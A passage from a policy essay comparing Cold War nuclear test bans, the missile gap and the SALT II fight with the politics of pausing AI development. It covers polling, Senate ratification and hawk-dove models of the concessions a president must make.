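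Teller was the treaty's most prominent critic. At a White House meeting on July 30, one official proposed polling Nobel Prize winners to show that most scientists disagreed with Teller, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*. At the hearings, Teller said that the United States needed atmospheric tests to perfect a missile defence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and several weapons scientists replied that the hard part of missile defence was radar and computing, which had little to do with nuclear tests. McNamara accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs but said that the United States led in the smaller ones it needed, and that the treaty would prolong that lead. The director of Los Alamos supported the treaty, while the director of Livermore opposed it.

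The other serious attack came from a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John Stennis, a Democrat from Mississippi. It concluded that the treaty had "serious—perhaps even formidable—military and technical disadvantages". *Senate Approves Test Ban* (FAS, 1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which had testified for the treaty, noted that the subcommittee quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. Stennis and Richard Russell, the chairman of the full committee, came out against the treaty, but apparently too late to move many votes.

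Kennedy also set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, ran its campaign and debated Teller on television several times, according to Wittner's *Looking Back*. Kennedy told the organisers on August 7 that their job was very tough and that they had his total support.

Surviving polls from the summer of 1963 show majority support for a test ban. Before the Moscow talks began, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found that 73% favoured an agreement and 17% opposed one. Of the 73%, 26 points came from people who attached conditions such as inspection. In August, Gallup found that 61% wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, 18% did not, and 21% had no opinion. The questions differ too much to show whether support rose or fell over the summer,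 but both results contradict the popular story that the committee won over a public that had opposed the treaty. Common Dreams (2013), for example, says that polls in August had 80% of the public against it.

Letters were an even worse guide to public opinion. In 1956 most people who wrote to Stevenson and the White House about testing backed Stevenson's plan, which the public opposed. Graham thinks the publication of polls changed the fight in 1963, because senators could now see support that had existed for years. Kennedy had not known about this support either. According to Graham, neither his pollster nor his security staff had noticed that people who opposed a moratorium would back an agreement, and Kennedy learned this from crowds' reactions to his speeches.

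The Joint Chiefs then told the Senate that the treaty's military disadvantages were not serious enough to make it unacceptable. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, wanted reassurance in writing. On September 10 Kennedy sent him and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, a letter with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" about the country's nuclear programme, and Dirksen backed the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on September 24.

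### What the Joint Chiefs got

The Chiefs had made their support conditional on four promises, which became known as safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reprints them in full. The Chiefs feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and that the country would drop its guard, and each promise addressed one way this could happen.

| Safeguard | The danger it was meant to prevent |
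|---|---|
| "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests | American weapons stop improving |
| Modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes | The best scientists leave for other work |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | The Soviet Union suddenly resumes, as in 1961 |
| Better monitoring of foreign tests | The Soviet Union cheats without being caught |

The government kept the first promise. In 1964, the first full year under the treaty, the United States carried out more than 40 tests, more than in any year before 1958. It carried out over 1,000 tests between 1945 and 1992, when it stopped. About two-thirds came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

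Underground tests also proved more useful than anyone had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear matters, credited tests since 1963 with making possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, which each carried several warheads. A critic in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military". Miller is milder but agrees that it did little to constrain either superpower's weapons programme.

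The treaty stopped the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests. None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again, although France and China, which refused to sign, did so for years. The treaty gave voters worried about radioactive dust what Kennedy had promised, but it did very little to slow the arms race.

### Did either president pay for it?

Eisenhower's approval rating averaged 64% during the moratorium and Kennedy's averaged 75%, according to Graham, both high for a president. Both men might have been more popular without the halt, but a serious backlash should have shown up in these ratings.

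Voters had little reason to punish Eisenhower and Kennedy for the pauses, because most cared more about other issues when they decided how to vote. When pollsters asked people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, between 1% and 5% mentioned nuclear testing. When pollsters did offer a list, about a third said they were interested in testing, so people had heard of the issue.

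Election results are weaker evidence. Eisenhower could not run again in 1960, and Kennedy, who won, had also campaigned for a test ban. Kennedy died before voters could judge him on the treaty. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, clearly thought the treaty was popular, because he ran a television advertisement in 1964 attacking his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, for voting against it. Johnson won by a landslide, though he would almost certainly have won without the advertisement.

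The blame asymmetry predicts that Kennedy should have suffered politically in September 1961, when the Soviet Union took a visible lead in testing after a halt that he had chosen to continue. He apparently didn't, perhaps because Khrushchev was the obvious person to blame and because Kennedy resumed testing within about two weeks, which was popular. Almost two years later, 82% still approved of the decision to resume, most often because they wanted to stay ahead of Russia. But the United States had more bombers and missiles throughout, so voters never saw their country lose the race. The episode shows that a president can survive a rival ending a pause, provided that the president can restart quickly and was ahead to begin with.

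The losses were nearly all in policy. Kennedy gave up the complete ban he wanted and promised the Pentagon a larger underground programme than it had been planning. Technical witnesses at the hearings suggested that the treaty did not by itself require much of an increase, which makes the extra testing look like a concession to win votes. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, call such concessions "side payments". Kennedy also had less room for a second deal, because many senators had voted yes reluctantly, and FAS mentioned reports that this was already discouraging him from further arms control.

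Kennedy may have conceded more than he needed to. Several of his advisers believed that he regretted not pressing for a complete ban once he learned how much the public liked the idea. He might not have got one, since it was ten votes short in the Senate and pollsters had not asked people to choose between different kinds of ban. Some of the concessions also did not last. In 1976 President Ford weakened the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on that readiness.

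### How far the parallel goes

People could measure the harm from fallout while the tests were going on. Scientists found radioactive strontium in the food supply, and a 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. New fallout stopped when the explosions stopped. A president who halted AI development to prevent a future disaster could not point to a similar measurable harm that the pause had stopped.

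This difference probably matters less than it seems, though. Between 1955 and 1961 the share of Americans with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17% to 56%, yet support for testing hardly changed, and 61% did not think the air then contained enough radiation to be dangerous. In the Harris poll of July 1963, only 10% cited fallout as their reason for wanting a ban. More people cited ending the tests or avoiding nuclear war, and the public can't see an averted war any more than it can see an averted AI disaster.

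Detection is a bigger problem for the comparison. Any country with the right instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, so the Senate did not have to trust Khrushchev. Underground tests were harder to identify, so the treaty left them out. A pause in AI development would also be hard to verify, like the underground ban that Kennedy could not get. Training an AI model produces no seismic waves or radioactive dust, and a data centre doing forbidden work can look much like one doing permitted work.

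The easier deal for AI would ban companies from releasing dangerous models to the public but let them keep training those models in private. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked this way. A leader could probably win support for such a ban from voters and the Pentagon for the same reasons Kennedy could win it for his treaty, but the race would continue out of public view.

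## How did the charge of falling behind work in the missile gap and SALT II campaigns?

While Eisenhower was halting nuclear tests and losing little popularity over it, he was losing an argument about missiles. Democrats said he was letting the Soviet Union pull ahead by refusing to spend enough to keep up. This falling-behind charge accuses a leader of letting a rival take the lead through restraint. Opponents of limits on AI now make it about China. Challengers used it in the presidential elections of 1960 and 1980 and won both. Eisenhower had declined to build missiles faster, and Jimmy Carter had cancelled some weapons and signed a treaty that capped others, but neither had stopped building missiles.

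### Sputnik and the missile estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had not yet managed either.

A month later Eisenhower received the secret Gaither report from a panel he had asked to study defences against a Soviet attack. The report warned of grave danger and proposed about $44 billion in extra spending, and its main findings soon reached the newspapers. Eisenhower sped up several missile programmes but rejected most of the proposed spending because he thought it would damage the economy.

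American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. In December 1957 they said it could have 500 ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Later forecasts were lower but still far too high. The figures below, from Bird and Bird's collection of essays and documents, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compare the February 1960 forecast with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

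| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann explains that the early forecasts described the most the Soviet Union could build rather than what it was likely to build. People compared this maximum with the number of missiles the United States planned, which made a gap almost inevitable.

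In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates announced that the forecasts now counted the missiles the Soviets would probably have. This was a better method, but the administration appeared to be shrinking the problem by redefining it. At a Senate hearing that month, Lyndon Johnson demanded that CIA director Allen Dulles explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

The armed services had money at stake. The Air Force, which would get most of the new American missiles, forecast the most Soviet missiles. In 1960 it predicted about 200 by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50. Officials leaked secret estimates to opposition politicians, and the Air Force's public warnings won support from senators including Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, who were all seeking the Democratic nomination for president.

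### Why Eisenhower could not disprove the gap

The usual explanation is that Eisenhower knew the gap was false but could not say how he knew. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union illegally since 1956. According to the National Park Service, their pictures proved that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but publishing them would have revealed what American spies could do. Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president and the Republican candidate in 1960, refused to use this intelligence to defend himself.

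Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the U-2 pictures did not prove that the Soviet Union lacked a large missile force. The CIA had to rule out every place in a vast country where missiles might be, and the U-2s had never covered most of them. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. The analysts did not take this as proof that the others were empty. Eisenhower had made their job harder by stopping the flights for 16 months, partly in the hope of an arms control deal.

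The U-2 flights were no longer secret by the campaign, since the Soviet Union had shot down one of the planes in May 1960 and captured the pilot. In an internal review, the CIA (1970) found that the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers had hardly changed by election day, so if Eisenhower had published everything his agencies believed, he would have helped Kennedy.

Better evidence came too late to help Nixon. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights combined, but the agencies did not cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 until September 1961. Meanwhile, Khrushchev was boasting about Soviet missile production. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

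Kennedy probably believed most of what he said about the missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a letter from Dulles to show that Dulles gave Kennedy a detailed briefing during the campaign that covered the gap. But the official forecast at the time still projected a large Soviet force. Thielmann criticizes Kennedy for preferring the Air Force's figures to those he heard from the administration, and for implying that a new president could quickly change the balance.

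### A promise most voters did not want

Kennedy made a military build-up his main foreign policy promise, although only 22% of voters told Gallup in 1960 that the country was spending too little on defence. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Friedman (2022) used the campaign's papers to explain this choice, which looks like a mistake in a close race.

Kennedy's advisers worried that Nixon, who had argued with Khrushchev on television, looked better able to stand up to the Soviet Union. A promise to build more weapons made Kennedy look vigorous, but it was not meant to match voters' opinions about the defence budget. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who advised the campaign, wrote that Kennedy's main aim on specific foreign issues should be to "enhance his image by demonstrating his knowledge and competence".

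Nixon also could not match the promise without admitting that Eisenhower had done too little. Kennedy's pollster, Louis Harris, noted that the best Nixon could do was tell voters that all was well. Kennedy thought he might have lost to Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican who wanted more defence spending and did not have to defend Eisenhower's record.

Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, argue instead that Kennedy's positions followed his private polls. Both accounts could be true if he followed the polls on most issues but not on defence.

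Friedman also tested whether hawkish positions still make candidates look strong. In 2021 he showed 1,000 Americans descriptions of imaginary presidential candidates, each with five foreign policy positions drawn at random from a list of 52. On a four-point scale, candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher for strength than candidates with five dovish ones. But respondents didn't agree with the hawkish candidates any more than they agreed with the dovish ones. For example, they tended to prefer candidates who would withdraw troops from Afghanistan, but thought candidates who would keep them there were stronger leaders.

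The experiment measured only how strong candidates looked, so Friedman studied voting using surveys of 8,480 people from the presidential elections of 1980 to 2008. People were more likely to vote for the candidate they thought would spend more on defence, even after he allowed for their party, their ideology and their own views on defence spending. He estimated that about half of this advantage came from looking like a stronger leader, though the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to all of it.

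The effect is modest. A typical difference between the candidates on defence spending changed perceptions of their strength about a seventh as much as a similar difference in the voter's party loyalty did. But it means a president could order a pause that most voters support and still look weak for ordering it.

### Did the missile gap elect Kennedy?

Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost anything could have decided the election, but nobody can show that the missile gap did. Foreign policy mattered to voters. In 1960, 61% of them named a foreign policy issue as the country's most important problem, a share not exceeded in any presidential election year since. But Pool told the campaign that particular positions on foreign issues would directly affect few votes.

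The economy also hurt Nixon. A recession had begun that spring, and unemployment passed 6% in October. Kennedy's slogan about getting America moving again covered both missiles and jobs, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

Ellis (2017), in *Leadership Experience in the Cold War*, argues that Kennedy handled Cuba, the Soviet Union and a dispute over two islands off China badly, but still convinced enough voters that he could lead the country in foreign affairs. If the missile gap won him votes, it probably did so by adding to that confidence. The charge of falling behind also worked against a Republican administration led by a former five-star general, so a president's military record does not fully protect him from it.

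### The campaign against SALT II

The second campaign was against the SALT II treaty. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers and left the Soviet Union with more than the United States. The Senate then insisted that the next agreement set equal limits.

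President Gerald Ford had nearly finished the SALT II agreement by 1976, when Ronald Reagan challenged him for the Republican nomination. Ford put the treaty on hold and stopped using the word "détente", the name for his policy of easing tensions with Moscow. The charge of falling behind had affected the treaty before Carter took office. Miller says Ford came to regret the delay.

The same year, the CIA let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, review its secret evidence on Soviet forces. Team B concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions and that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Its reasoning sometimes resembled that behind the missile gap claims of 1960. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for tracking submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have one that nobody had seen.

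Several members of Team B joined the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, academics and others who began campaigning for a tougher Soviet policy just after Carter won the 1976 election. One was Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report.

The hawks first targeted Paul Warnke, Carter's choice to negotiate the treaty, because they thought he was too soft. The Senate confirmed him in 1977 by 58 votes to 40, but 40 were more than enough to block a treaty. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, thinks this fight damaged public confidence in the negotiations, perhaps fatally.

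Carter then gave his opponents more to use against him. In June 1977 he cancelled the B-1, a new supersonic bomber, because he thought older B-52s with cruise missiles could do the same job for less money. Cruise missiles are small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets and explode. In April 1978 he postponed production of the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and was meant for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. He had spent months urging nervous allies to accept the bomb, so the decision made him look indecisive as well as weak.

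Neither decision was part of a deal with the Soviet Union, so opponents could say that Carter was giving up weapons for nothing in return. Platt argues that Carter lost much of the public's confidence in his toughness because of the two decisions, whatever their merits, and his plan to withdraw troops from South Korea. That loss mattered for the treaty because polls in 1977 and 1978 found that people's opinion of SALT depended most on whether they trusted the negotiators to protect American interests.

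The American Security Council, a group that lobbied for higher defence spending, made the whole case in a half-hour film, *Salt Syndrome*, in 1979. The film called the cancellation of the B-1 bomber part of a "unilateral disarmament" that had begun in the 1960s. It contrasted the B-1 with the Soviet Backfire, saying that a new Backfire entered service every twelve days. It gave Carter no credit for choosing cruise missiles instead of the B-1, and ended by telling viewers to call their senators.

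The film also reported polling in which 77% of registered voters favoured some limit on nuclear arms, but 80% said they would oppose an agreement that left out some Soviet missiles and bombers able to hit the United States. The question behind the 80% figure described the treaty by one of its least attractive features. The film did not mention that SALT II also left out American missiles and aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

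The most alarming claim in the campaign against SALT II was that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their underground silos. Hawks called this the "window of vulnerability", because the danger would last until the United States had new weapons that could survive an attack. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 of its largest missiles, which could carry ten warheads each, for a total of 3,080 warheads, or nearly three for each of the 1,054 American ICBMs.

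The arithmetic was sound, but it covered only the American missiles in silos. A Soviet strike that destroyed every silo would still have left American submarines and any bombers that had taken off. Miller accepts that the silos were becoming vulnerable but says the United States would have kept enough weapons to retaliate.

Carter was slow to answer these attacks. His officials said little about the concessions they had won because they feared that publicity would wreck the talks. They also barred senior Pentagon officials from publicly promoting the treaty until it reached the Senate. When they defended the treaty, they often presented it as a modest step towards a better agreement, which gave supporters of arms control little reason to fight for it. Meanwhile, Carter was bargaining with Senator Sam Nunn over defence spending.

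### The hawks' case

The hawks made a serious argument that the United States had tried restraint and the Soviet Union had not returned it. America stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union passed the American total around 1969 and kept building. After the 1972 agreement, it deployed several new missiles that were more accurate and carried more warheads. Dodge (2026) still defends this view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that rivals build weapons to serve their own political goals and pay little attention to whether the United States sets a good example.

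Like the Joint Chiefs in 1963, the hawks feared that a treaty would make Americans relax, and that Congress would then stop paying for new weapons. The Soviet Union, which had no free press or elections, would face no such pressure to cut spending. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* listed each side's assumptions, and the first disagreement was over whether Soviet leaders shared the American desire to limit nuclear arms.

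The hawks also doubted that anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many missiles a factory had made or how many warheads a missile carried. A speaker in the film compared judging a cruise missile's range from a photograph to working out how far a parked car could drive. Senator Jake Garn accused the government of hiding Soviet violations of the earlier agreement. In early 1979 the revolution in Iran also deprived the United States of listening posts it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests.

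The Soviet Union did build up its forces, tripling its warheads between 1971 and 1980. But the United States doubled its own from a much higher starting point, and Miller notes that the American lead in warheads was larger at the end of the decade than at the beginning. The film compared launchers, bombers and explosive power, measures on which the Soviet Union was ahead, but gave no total for warheads. It also claimed that the Soviet Union had nearly perfected a beam weapon that would throw "giant lightning bolts" at incoming missiles, but no such weapon ever appeared.

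Verification was weak in places, though the treaty made it easier by limiting launchers, which satellites could count, and by assuming that every missile carried the largest number of warheads the Soviet Union had ever tested on that type. The Senate Intelligence Committee was broadly satisfied, but Senator John Glenn, a Democrat and former astronaut, was not. In November 1977 he had asked for a simple table showing which weapons the United States could monitor. The administration did not send one until the following June, and it came without the president's endorsement.

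Dodge's point about restraint is harder to settle. Soviet leaders kept building after the United States stopped adding launchers. But they had also built rapidly in the early 1960s, when the United States was far ahead, so American strength had not stopped them either.

### Support for the treaty collapses

Support for SALT II fell quickly during 1979, the year Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it. NBC News and the Associated Press asked people three times whether they favoured the agreement.

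| 1979 | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Gallup counted only people it considered informed and found a smaller decline in support, from three to one in favour in March to an even split in September.

Much of this drop came before the two events that people usually blame for the treaty's failure. Support in the NBC poll had already fallen 22 points by July. The Soviet brigade in Cuba became a scandal at the end of August, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. The hawks' campaign is a plausible cause of the drop, but Carter was also very unpopular that summer, amid petrol shortages and high inflation, and some people may have turned against the treaty because it was his. The invasion does not seem to have changed many minds about the treaty itself, because Gallup still found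 an even split in March 1980.

Most Americans knew very little about SALT II. In January 1979 a large majority could not say which countries were taking part in the talks. The Committee on the Present Danger found similar ignorance in its own poll that March, and the results also suggested that opinion could move easily. Only 20% of respondents supported the treaty. Of those with an opinion, 71% either opposed it or wanted more protection for American interests first. Those who wanted more protection might have accepted a slightly different treaty, so the poll did not show that all 71% opposed arms control.

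The Senate never voted on the treaty. Miller says that even sympathetic senators were glad to avoid a vote once they saw how strong the opposition was. Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, faced a hard re-election fight in Idaho. He announced the news of the Soviet brigade himself and demanded its removal before the Senate approved the treaty, but he still lost his seat. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if Carter had finished it eight to twelve months earlier.

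### Did the charge defeat Carter?

Reagan accused Carter of weakness and of leaning towards unilateral disarmament, and beat him in 44 states. Voters had other strong reasons to want a new president. Prices had risen by about 13% in a year, unemployment was above 7%, and by election day Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for exactly a year.

The hostage crisis had nothing to do with missiles, but it also made Carter look weak. The American Security Council's film, made before the crisis began, had blamed Soviet strength for Carter's decision to recall an aircraft carrier he had sent towards Iran. Someone who thought Carter was weak in 1980 might have had the hostages, the B-1 or the treaty in mind, and probably did not separate them. The economy very likely lost him more votes than any weapon did, and the hostages were a far more visible humiliation than a cancelled bomber.

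Reagan also had an advantage that Kennedy had lacked, because he could look strong by promising a military buildup that voters wanted. The share of Americans who told Gallup that defence spending was too low rose from 8% in 1969 to 32% in 1978 and 51% in 1981. In Friedman's surveys, 1980 was the only election year in which the median voter wanted higher defence spending.

Reagan's voters still wanted arms control, though. In a Harris poll soon after the election, 64% agreed with him that the United States should scrap SALT II and negotiate again, but 83% said an agreement to limit nuclear arms was vital.

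### What the accusers did in office

In February 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States had at least as many ICBMs in service as the Soviet Union throughout the years of the supposed gap. By autumn Kennedy was worried that the Soviet Union might believe what he had said about American weakness. Reeves recounts in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy sent McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, to give a speech describing how strong the country really was, and edited the speech line by line.

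Being wrong about the missile gap did Kennedy no obvious political harm. He went ahead with a large missile build-up, which eventually gave the United States the 1,054 ICBMs that hawks called inadequate in 1979.

Reagan restored the B-1 bomber and ordered production of neutron weapons in 1981, but he did little to close the "window of vulnerability." In 1983 a commission he had appointed recommended putting the new MX missile in existing silos, which hawks had said the Soviet Union could destroy.

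Reagan also did not scrap SALT II. Platt found that his administration was still keeping to its terms in 1982, although the Senate had never approved the treaty. One reason, by the hawks' own argument, is that the Soviet Union could have expanded faster if both countries had dropped the limits. The hawks had complained that it was producing new missiles while Carter had closed the only American ICBM production line. Reagan did not break the limits until November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

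## Does it take a hawk to show restraint, and what must a dove pay?

Kennedy and Reagan both won the presidency after accusing the other party of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, and both later signed arms treaties with the Soviets that the Senate approved by wide margins. Carter, who had called for eliminating all nuclear weapons in his inaugural address, never got a Senate vote on the arms treaty he signed with them. Political scientists often explain this contrast by arguing that people trust restraint more when it comes from a hawk. A dove can still win approval for an agreement, but usually has to make concessions to sceptics.

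### When the rival does not stop too

In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) studied leaders of countries in international rivalries between 1950 and 1990. He used event-history analysis, which estimates how a leader's risk of losing office at any given time depends on the leader's actions and circumstances. Leaders who offered cooperation that the rival did not return were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line.

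Colaresi calls the first group doves for their actions, not their reputations. A lifelong hawk who stopped a weapons programme and got nothing in return would count as one. His result is therefore mainly a warning about unilateral pauses, whoever orders them. Eisenhower and Kennedy largely avoided pausing unilaterally, because the Soviet Union also stopped testing for most of the moratorium and Kennedy resumed soon after the Soviets did.

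The pattern doesn't prove that these leaders lost their jobs because their offers failed. A leader who is already in trouble may risk a peace initiative, which would make the offer look more damaging than it was. But leaders who fear a backlash may make offers only when they are popular or expect a good response, which would hide some of the political damage.

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who hears about which policy. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked people to judge a government that offered another country a reward for changing its behaviour. People preferred policies that worked, whether hawkish or dovish, but they were more forgiving of a failed policy if it was hawkish. A president who races and gets a bad result may therefore lose less support than one who pauses and gets an equally bad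 result.

Opponents can make the penalty worse. Colaresi's book *Scare Tactics* describes "rivalry outbidding", in which politicians benefit from stirring up fear of a rival, making it harder for anyone to compromise. Kennedy did this in 1960 over Soviet missiles. Doves may respond by acting tougher. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ*, which covers leaders from 1919 to 2001, reports that hawks start more international crises than doves, but the difference shrinks as leaders become more likely to lose power.

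### Why people believe a hawk

Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communism when he visited China in 1972. "Only Nixon could go to China" has since become a saying about hawks who make peace.

The reasoning behind the saying is based on a president knowing more about the rival than voters do. Voters can't check the intelligence reports, but they can ask whether this president would have ordered a pause even if the rival were going to keep racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters see an even chance that a pause would be safe, meaning that the rival would stop too. A dovish president would order the pause every time it was safe and 80% of the time it was not. A hawkish president would order it 40% of the time it was safe and 5% of the time it was not. Voters should then put the chance that a pause is safe at 56%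 if the dove orders it and 89% if the hawk does.

With AI, voters would also want to know whether the technology was dangerous enough to justify stopping, and a president's record on China gives them little evidence of that. A president who was tough on China but had always distrusted AI companies might convince people that China would stop, but not that the danger was real. A president who had been both hostile to China and enthusiastic about AI would be the most convincing person to order a pause.

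In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to compare reactions to hawkish and dovish leaders who sought better relations with an enemy. Hawks got more support. People were more confident that the policy was right when a hawk pursued it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained even when the effort failed, so a hawk seems to have some protection against the penalty Colaresi found. In a real dispute the protection would probably be weaker, because rivals within the hawk's own party would argue that the leader had gone soft.

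*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) uses a mathematical model to examine which leaders are likely to start cooperating with a rival state. Two states that distrust each other interact twice, and each tries to learn whether the other is willing to cooperate. Between rounds, voters in one state choose between a more hawkish party and a more dovish one. In the model, when trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate from the hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the other state to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it.

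A likely reason is that the next election is less of a threat to a hawk's agreement, since doves who win will usually want to keep it. Hawks who win may scrap an agreement made by a dove, as Trump scrapped Biden's AI rules after returning to office.

### How a dove can buy an endorsement

Kreps and colleagues accept that hawks have an advantage but argue that doves can reach arms agreements too. They say that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could also have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They use the term "ratification premium" for the additional side payments that a dovish president must make to get an arms agreement approved.

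Their model has three people in it. The president negotiates a treaty. The pivotal legislator is the senator whose vote decides whether the treaty gets its two-thirds majority. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence, is usually more hawkish than most colleagues, and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Each of them judges the country's military effort by the same formula:

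*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the fraction of its resources that the country devotes to the military, and *r* is the same fraction for its rival. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second part is the country's share of what the two states are competing for, which rises with its own military effort and falls with the rival's. *g* measures how much a person cares about that competition, so it is high for hawks and low for doves.

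A treaty commits both states to cut their effort. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its promise, but the pivotal senator does not. If the president would refuse to make the cuts alone, the senator can infer from the proposal that the rival is trustworthy. But some presidents are so dovish that they would make the cuts even if the rival cheated. When such a president proposes a treaty, the senator can't tell whether the cuts are safe or the president simply wanted them. The endorser's opinion then becomes valuable, and the endorser can demand something in return for it.

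### The model applied to a pause

The same reasoning applies to the length of a pause as to the size of arms cuts. In an invented example, the president wants a twelve-month pause and would accept nine months even if the rival kept going. The pivotal senator would accept up to six months if the rival stopped too, and the endorser up to three. Neither senator would accept any pause if the rival kept going.

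The president can always get a three-month pause approved. The endorser will support one only if it is safe, so the pivotal senator can trust the endorsement and vote yes.

Without a side payment, proposing a pause of between three and six months is a gamble. The pivotal senator would like a safe five-month pause, but the endorser thinks five months is too long and won't support it. If the senator approved every such proposal, this president would also propose five-month pauses that the rival was going to ignore. So the senator has to reject some five-month proposals, including some that are safe.

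The appendix by Kreps and colleagues gives formulas for how often this happens. Suppose the senator starts with even odds that the rival will stop, and will approve a five-month pause only if at least 80% sure of it. A president who knows that the rival will cheat then proposes the pause a quarter of the time, which leaves the senator 80% sure when a proposal arrives. Suppose also that an approved pause gains that president one point and a rejected one loses two. The senator must approve two-thirds of proposals, because at that rate that president would gain nothing by bluffing more often. A president with a safe five-month pause would therefore lose the vote a third of the time.

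Now suppose the president can offer extra defence spending. The endorser would support a six-month pause for $10 billion if the rival was going to stop, but would want $30 billion if the rival was going to carry on, because pausing would then be much more dangerous. The president offers $10 billion and the endorser accepts. The pivotal senator knows that the endorser was paid, but also that $10 billion would not have been enough if the pause were unsafe. A president who was hiding the rival's plans would have to pay $30 billion, and the senator would take that price as a warning and vote no.

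Paying the pivotal senator directly would cost the president more than paying the endorser. The senator does not know what the rival will do, so the payment would have to be too large for a president with an unsafe pause to match. The endorser already knows, so the president only has to compensate the endorser for the extra months.

Even with a payment, this president gets a pause of six months at most, half of what they wanted. They might decide that isn't worth $10 billion and either settle for three months without paying or take the gamble. In general, a more dovish president will try to buy a longer pause and will pay more for it.

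The argument depends on senators seeing everything the president offered for the endorsement and knowing the endorser well enough to recognise a suspicious deal. Kreps and colleagues think a favour unrelated to defence would look unseemly and make the endorser less convincing, so they expect presidents to offer more military effort in areas the treaty does not cover. For an AI pause, the hardest condition to meet is that the endorser must know whether the rival will stop. Some senators in 1979 had spent years studying Soviet missiles, but it isn't clear that any senator knows as much about what Chinese AI labs are doing.

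Party politics increases the concessions a president must make to win Senate votes. In the model, a senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator, so nobody can tell the two apart from their votes. As the parties move further apart, more presidents have to make concessions, and the concessions get larger. Some presidents will avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which the next president can cancel more easily than a treaty.

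### What four presidents paid

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, each pair with one agreement made under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. One pair was the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) and its replacement, New START, which both limited the warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy.

| Agreement | President | Senate vote | What the president gave |
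|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | New submarines and bombers that he already wanted |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | About 4% real growth in defence spending |
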